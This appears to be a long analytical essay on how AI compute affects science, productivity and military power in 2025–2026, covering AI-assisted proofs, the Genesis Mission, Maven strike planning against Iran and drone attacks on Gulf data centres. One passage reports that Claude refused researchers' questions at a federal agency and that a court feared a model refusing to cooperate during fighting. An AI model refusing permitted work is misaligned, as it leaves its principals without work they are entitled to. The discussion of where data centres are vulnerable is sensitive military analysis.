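AI's effect on science is much easier to see. Carollo and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2026 resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. In November AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had tried to prove since 1859. The same month OpenAI released solutions to two problems in optimisation. The mathematician Sophie Huiberts calls them the field's two big open problems in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026). One solution is a new kind of efficient algorithm for linear programming, the method that airlines and factories use to plan schedules.

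On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. An unreleased Claude model had found the results. One paper describes a faster quantum attack on certain lattice problems, while the other three support the security of some lattice systems. In the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers found that the attack does not break the current American standards, but the panel expects others to improve it.

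The results in biology are more modest. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) describes how general-purpose models designed new proteins through reasoning and code, with specialised biology models helping to supply sequences and choose candidates. In laboratory tests, at least one protein based on the designs showed signs of attaching to each of the five targets. UA.News reports that about 11 percent of the designs showed signs of attaching to their target. These are early tests, and a protein that attaches to its target can still fail as a medicine.

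Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used more compute than most other AI laboratories at the end of 2025, but that Google and Meta as whole companies had more. These results therefore give only limited support to the view that scientific leadership follows compute. Much less is known about how much compute any one result took. Building the model and using it to find a proof require separate amounts of compute. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on the Abilene campus, and few countries have a site that large, but finding a single proof may take a tiny fraction of that capacity.

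University researchers have had similar success with a model they did not build. In November the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song solved a decades-old problem about the cheapest way to connect a network. They wrote that the main ideas of the solution were "entirely generated by AI", in this case GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI sells to the public. Scott Aaronson (2026) describes the paper in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* and says that such use of AI is now standard in theoretical computer science. A university with eight GPUs could get little out of the transformer after 2017, but by 2026 it could rent a finished model.

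Publication also limits the national advantage, because mathematicians everywhere can use a proof once it is public. European weather services similarly overtook the American one with methods that Americans had published. A developer with an unreleased model can get results first and decide when to share them, but that advantage belongs to a company and lasts only until others have a model as good.

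### Public compute for scientists

The Genesis Mission, run by the Department of Energy, is the largest American programme to give scientists AI. President Trump created it by executive order in November 2025. Its director, Darío Gil, wants to double within a decade the productivity of the $1 trillion that the United States spends on research each year, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*. The programme received more than 5,000 proposals and started 297 projects in its first year.

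About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, and companies have promised another $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and similar help, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. The companies' total is little more than a quarter of what Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026. The twelve larger projects announced in October will share $159 million, which Anthropic would have spent on compute in a little over three days at that rate.

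ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* (2026) describes a wide range of work, including a virtual copy of a fusion machine, a fivefold larger database of RNA structures and an attempt to cut parts of chip design from months to minutes. These are mostly goals so far. The Department of Energy selected its first projects only in July 2026, and after a year the programme has more to show in partners and awards than in discoveries.

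Genesis's funding may not grow as planned. Both houses of Congress rejected the White House's request for a $1.2 billion budget for the department's AI and quantum office. A Senate committee's draft would allow about $468 million for work related to Genesis. Gil has disputed reports that his office is taking money from other research to pay for Genesis (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). If the reports are right, Genesis adds less to American science than its budget suggests, because some of the money would have paid for research anyway.

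### What an early gain would look like

Ding's theory predicts a long wait between an invention and its effect on productivity, and only four years have passed since ChatGPT's release. Steam made its largest contribution to British growth about eight decades after Watt's engine, and electric motors took four decades to transform American factories, a precedent that Rinehart (2026) cited to a Senate committee.

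Economists call a similar pattern the productivity J-curve, and Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's blog, has applied it to AI. Companies first spend time and money on training people and reorganising work. Official statistics mostly don't count this as output, so measured productivity can dip before it rises. The idea is plausible, but productivity figures would also be weak today if AI's benefits were never going to arrive. Telling these two cases apart requires evidence that companies are reorganising work.

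In a Microsoft survey of 20,000 workers who use AI in ten countries, company culture, support from managers and staff development were more than twice as closely linked to the benefits workers reported as the workers' own attitudes were. Goron reports in *Ireland rises to third globally for AI adoption* that 63 percent of workers in Ireland use AI at work but only 40 percent say they have had enough training. Both findings agree with Ding's emphasis on ordinary skills, though they rest on workers' own accounts.

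AI could still arrive faster than electricity did, since a company can subscribe to a model without rebuilding anything. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) shows Americans taking it up faster than they took up the personal computer or the internet. The effect on growth depends on how much of the work changes and by how much:

extra productivity growth a year = share of work affected × gain in output per hour / years taken

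If the 16 percent of American employees who use AI daily became 10 percent more productive over four years, and nobody else gained, productivity would grow 0.4 percentage points a year faster (0.16 × 10 / 4). That is about as much as steam engines and railways together added at their peak. If those employees gained 3 percent instead, the increase would be 0.12 points a year, too small to detect in statistics where quarterly productivity growth went from 2.1 to 3.6 percent in the middle of 2026.

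Software is the most likely place to find an early gain. Microsoft reports that programmers worldwide uploaded changes to GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, 78 percent more often in early 2026 than a year before, though this measures the volume of code rather than its usefulness. American employment of software developers rose by 8.5 percent in 2025 to about 2.2 million, so companies were not simply replacing programmers.

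Supporters of the leading-sector theory can cite the large, fast-growing revenues of companies that sell AI and chips. Under Ding's theory, the evidence would be faster productivity growth in many ordinary industries at once, as in 13 of 14 groups of American manufacturers in the 1920s. That has not happened yet. American manufacturing productivity grew at an annual rate of only 0.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026.

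Comparing countries would help separate the effect of owning compute from the effect of using AI. In France and South Korea, a larger share of people use AI than in the United States, but companies own few of the chips. If owning compute matters more, American productivity should grow faster than theirs. If using AI matters more, they should keep pace with the United States as long as they can rent the compute they need.

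## Computing capacity and military strength, 2025–2026

AI's effects on war can be seen sooner than its effects on productivity, which may take economists years to measure. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and American forces relied on AI to plan strikes more than in any earlier war. A day later Iranian drones hit commercial data centres in the Gulf. These events are the best evidence so far of what compute adds to military strength and how easily an enemy can destroy it.

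### Where the chips have to be

Armed forces can use compute in at least five ways. Some need large data centres, while others need a chip small enough to fly.

| Use | What the chips do | Where they can be |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Search images, intercepted messages and reports | Mostly large data centres |
| Planning and logistics | Match targets with weapons, schedule flights and supplies | Data centres, or servers at a headquarters |
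| Cyber operations | Find flaws in software and write code to exploit them | Large data centres |
| Weapons design | Simulate explosions, airflow and materials | Government supercomputers or large data centres |
| Autonomous weapons | Recognise and follow a target without an operator | Data centres for training, then a small chip on the weapon |

Weapons design is the oldest of these uses. Physicists ran calculations for the hydrogen bomb on ENIAC before it was used to forecast the weather. The Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California now simulates nuclear warheads on El Capitan, a supercomputer with about 44,000 AMD chips, less than half the number of chips the Abilene campus had at the end of 2025. American designers can also check their simulations against records of more than a thousand test explosions, and no rival can buy those records.

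Cyber operations probably gain the most from central compute, because an attacker can run thousands of copies of a model at once and may need only one to succeed. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 partners because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

Autonomous weapons need the least computing capacity. A drone can't reach a data centre once jamming cuts its radio link, so it carries a small chip that runs a simple vision model. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in 2025 that such guidance raised the share of Ukrainian drones reaching their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. The chips are far too slow to fall under the American limits on AI chips.

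### Commercial models on secret networks

The American military rents most of its computing from commercial clouds, according to Cowan's *The Soldier's Servant*. The Army is also letting a company put a large data centre, due to open in 2027, on its base at Fort Bliss. The company may sell spare capacity to its own customers and will pay its rent in computing time.

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies. In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight companies (SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle) to run their AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use" (War Department, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*). Breaking Defense (2026) reported that some of the companies were still settling the details, and officials did not say what the contracts were worth.

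According to the same announcement, 1.3 million staff had used GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform, in five months and had sent tens of millions of prompts. That is an average of about 15 to 75 prompts each, or a few a week at most. Staff had also set up hundreds of thousands of AI agents, which can use much more computing, but the low number of prompts suggests that most people were only trying out the platform.

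Published budgets do not separate AI clearly from other technology. WinBuzzer's *Pentagon Clears 8 AI Firms for Classified IL6/IL7 Networks* (2026) reports that the Pentagon sought $961.6 billion for 2026, with $33.7 billion, or 3.5 percent, for science, technology and autonomous systems. The request for autonomous systems alone was $13.4 billion. Haranas's *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to invest $220 billion in 2026, mostly in infrastructure. The American military therefore depends on an industry that civilian customers pay for. Cowan calls data centres military technology, citing government reports and orders that justify them by national defence. Those documents explain why officials help the industry, but companies would be building most of the data centres anyway.

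### A developer's terms of use

Anthropic said in 2024 that it was the first company to put a frontier model on classified American networks, yet it was missing from the list of eight. The Pentagon had wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses". *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, by Harris and Cho, describes the two exceptions Anthropic asked for, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic considered current models too unreliable for such weapons. On 27 February, the day before the war, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk and that military contractors could no longer do business with it.

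Agencies like the Pentagon had six months to phase out Claude, and the military used it in war during that time. Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, the software that American forces used to plan strikes on Iran, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ.

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. In August a federal judge in California threw out one of them as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible operation would break its terms of use. The judges found it reasonable to fear that a model might refuse to cooperate during fighting and cost lives, even if its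 developer meant no harm (Steptoe, 2026, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

The Pentagon had little financial leverage over Anthropic, because a $200 million contract was only about 0.4 percent of Anthropic's annualized sales, which had reached $47 billion by May. Anthropic had little leverage over the Pentagon either, since competitors were willing to take its place. The exclusion may still disadvantage the government. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former officials told the court the Pentagon remained interested in Mythos for its hacking abilities. Amazon, which runs much of Anthropic's computing, kept its own place on the classified networks, and a cloud company can serve the military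 whichever developer the Pentagon excludes.

### Thirteen thousand targets

Maven grew out of a project that the Pentagon began in 2017 to find objects in drone video, and the software company Palantir now supplies it. Defense One (2026) describes the steps in planning a strike. Intelligence staff build a database of possible targets and a list of places to spare, such as schools. Specialists match targets with weapons, a lawyer advises the commander, and planners write the orders for aircrews. Maven shortens some of these steps, though people must still select every target. CSET reports that a 20-person Army team using Maven did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003.

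American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of operations against Iran. Their commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, called this nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). DefenseScoop reported that the total had passed 5,500 by 11 March, and Breaking Defense reported that the Pentagon's AI chief told a conference it had reached 13,000 after 38 days. The rate therefore fell from about 460 targets a day in the first 12 days to about 290 a day afterwards. The AI software is unlikely to have become slower, so the supply of aircraft, munitions or worthwhile targets was probably the limit by then.

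On the first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, killing 123 children. The site was once part of a military compound but had long operated openly as a school. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, citing Bloomberg, reports that Pentagon investigators blamed faulty intelligence, old images and heavy dependence on AI. Some staff had expected Maven to warn them about outdated information. The order for an overwhelming first assault had left less time for checks, and the Pentagon had cut its civilian-protection staff. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. A UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. More compute would not have prevented it, because the data were wrong and too few people were checking them.

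Nine months after the first strikes, the United States had not won. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and oil tankers in the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". The war supports the narrow claim that AI lets a well-equipped military plan strikes much faster. It also shows that a country with almost no AI compute can hold out against the country with most of it.

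### Drones against data centres

On 1 March Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and another landed near a third in Bahrain. It was the first time military action had disrupted a big American technology company's data centre, according to Zawya's *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes*. The strikes damaged the buildings, cut the power and started fires, and the water used on the fires did further damage. Banking apps and company systems in the region stopped working. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they attacked Amazon because it supported the American military.

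Amazon divides each cloud region into at least three zones, far enough apart that one accident should not affect them all but within 100 kilometres of each other, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). If one data centre fails, others take over its work. The design relies on failures being rare and independent, which they are not when an enemy chooses the targets. Iranian strikes damaged several zones in Bahrain. Amazon said in September that it could not restore data stored only in one of the UAE's three zones, though most customers had recovered from backups or by copying their data to other regions. More than 130 services at the Emirati site and 140 in Bahrain were still disrupted, and only five at each had returned, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*,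 a Wall Street Journal report. The UAE normally requires companies to keep data in the country, but it let some move theirs abroad.

Iran then threatened a much larger target, Stargate UAE, OpenAI's planned site near Abu Dhabi. In April its armed forces released a video with a map of the site and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Reuters confirmed that the site was close to Al Dhafra, an air base that hosts American troops (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). Iran has not carried out the threat.

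The attacks made building in the Gulf more expensive. War insurance there became 19 times as expensive, reaching $5 million for every $100 million of cover, according to an estimate cited by Phillips-Robins and colleagues. AI data centres cost at least $50 billion per gigawatt, so insuring a one-gigawatt site at that rate would cost at least $2.5 billion, about a tenth of the yearly revenue in the Carnegie model. Insurers have also reduced how much they will cover. Premiums in the model are far lower, at 0.5 percent of capital costs a year in a short war and 1 percent in a long one. Even so, when combined with delays and higher construction costs, they put the UAE 1.7 percent behind the United States in a short war.

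The Emirati government had planned to put 5 gigawatts of data centres on one campus of 26 square kilometres, but four people told Reuters that it would now probably spread them around the country. Officials were considering air defences, underground halls and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains. Work on the first gigawatt, a $30 billion project, had "never stopped", and the first 200 megawatts were nearly finished by October, an executive told El Colombiano (*¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*). OpenAI had still not signed a lease in September, but in November it signed other agreements in Abu Dhabi covering energy, investment and public services (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). Investors have become more cautious about the Gulf but have not abandoned it.

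### A few large, fragile buildings

Compute is much more concentrated than coal or oil. Clancy and Naugle list Epoch AI figures for 11 of the largest AI data centres, which add up to about 3 million H100-equivalents, or 15 percent of all H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. They estimate that the largest needs about 55,000 square metres of floor space, less than eight football pitches. Bombing a coalfield out of production would be very hard, but data centres are more like Germany's synthetic fuel plants, which Allied bombers almost shut down within five months.

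A data centre also depends on its power supply, which is harder to hide and slow to replace because of the wait for transformers. On-site turbines reduce dependence on the grid but are easy to see from the air.

Inference can be dispersed across scattered buildings, but training is harder to spread out because the chips must be closely connected. A country already at war might accept this limit on training, because it could fight with the models it had.

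A data centre's distance from an enemy matters more to its safety than the design of its buildings. The Gulf sites are within 200 miles of Iran, while an enemy that fired missiles at Texas would be attacking a nuclear power. American data centres are at greater risk from sabotage and hacking than from missiles. The most exposed buildings in the supply chain may be TSMC's factories in Taiwan, which are within range of Chinese missiles. Destroying them would stop nearly everyone from replacing their chips, not just the owner of a single data centre.

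### Counting power in zettaFLOPS

Clancy and Naugle extend their analogy with air forces to data centres, which are physical targets, like airfields and aircraft carriers. In June 2026 they proposed measuring a nation's total computing in zettaFLOPS and counting its frontier models in the newest generation, the last three generations and all generations. A separate measure, sovereignty, is the share of its computing and models that a nation controls itself.

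They credit an H100 with 4 petaFLOPS, so the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 come to 80 zettaFLOPS. They then allow for idle time and for chips that wait for data from memory. If Z is the installed total and a the share used for training, their assumptions give:

delivered compute = Z × [0.8a + 0.4(1 − a)] × 0.1

If 70 percent of compute goes to training, which is Clancy and Naugle's figure for recent years, their corrections reduce 80 zettaFLOPS to about 5.4. They checked the corrections against the reported training times of models. Their estimates ranged from 0.69 to 1.76 times the true figure and averaged 1.05, which is good for such rough assumptions.

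The unit depends on the number format. Four petaFLOPS is Nvidia's highest advertised speed for an H100, using 8-bit numbers. With 16-bit numbers an H100 reaches about 1 petaFLOPS, so the same chips would total 20 zettaFLOPS. This does not affect comparisons between countries if everyone uses the same convention. Applying the same memory correction to all chips matters more, because Huawei's have much less memory than Nvidia's. The model counts are also arbitrary, as Clancy and Naugle acknowledge of their assumption that five frontier models make a generation.

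The analogy with air power fails in some important ways. Anyone who steals a model's parameters can run the model, whereas an air force can't copy its best fighter. Armed forces have their own aircraft, but most compute serves advertisers, programmers and chatbot users. A contract or an order is enough to move that compute to military work, if the military has work ready for it.

Based on Epoch AI's shares, the United States has about 58 zettaFLOPS of computing capacity, China has 8 and Iran has almost none. Anyone who had used these figures to predict the war with Iran would have wrongly expected a quick American victory. Counting aircraft would have led to the same error, so the analogy with air power holds in that respect too.

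### Drones, munitions and organisation

Cheap weapons have done much of the damage in recent wars. Ukraine's defence ministry bought more than 1.5 million small attack drones in 2024 and planned to buy 4.5 million in 2025. Iran launched more than 2,800 drones and missiles at the UAE alone. Its Shahed drones cost perhaps $20,000 to $50,000 each, while an American Patriot interceptor costs around $4 million.

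Interceptors are scarce as well as expensive. By American press estimates, American forces fired at least 100 THAAD interceptors, which shoot down ballistic missiles, during the 12-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. Manufacturers had delivered about a dozen in the previous year. More computing capacity would not have closed that gap quickly. In a long war, the number of drones and missiles that factories can make still matters, as the number of tanks and aircraft did in the world wars.

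Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania and former Pentagon official, has a broader objection to counting equipment. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) he argues that who benefits from a military innovation depends on how much money it takes and how far armed forces must change the way they work. The second factor depends on their willingness to experiment and how attached they are to their existing tasks. He calls this adoption-capacity theory. Britain had the first true aircraft carrier in 1918, but the American and Japanese navies worked out how to win battles with massed carrier aircraft. Horowitz has since compared AI to the combustion engine, which gave armies an advantage only once they had built new ways of fighting around it.

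Maven's record fits the theory. The Pentagon started the project nine years before the Iran war, and Army units spent years practising with it. The Pentagon could order Claude out of its systems because it had other suppliers, but it could not have made up for those years of practice in 2026. The school in Minab also fits, since the software's users had not developed the habit of questioning it. Iran had almost no advanced chips, but its forces knew how to use cheap drones and missiles in large numbers.

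Horowitz's theory shares a weakness with Ding's, because a military's capacity to adapt is hard to judge before a war. Possessing the technology also still matters alongside organisation. Iran could not have hit 1,000 targets in a day however much it practised, and armed forces that rent American models depend on American permission. The evidence also comes from the AI of early 2026. If models become able to run large fleets of drones or break into an enemy's networks within hours, the country with the most compute could gain far more than faster target lists.
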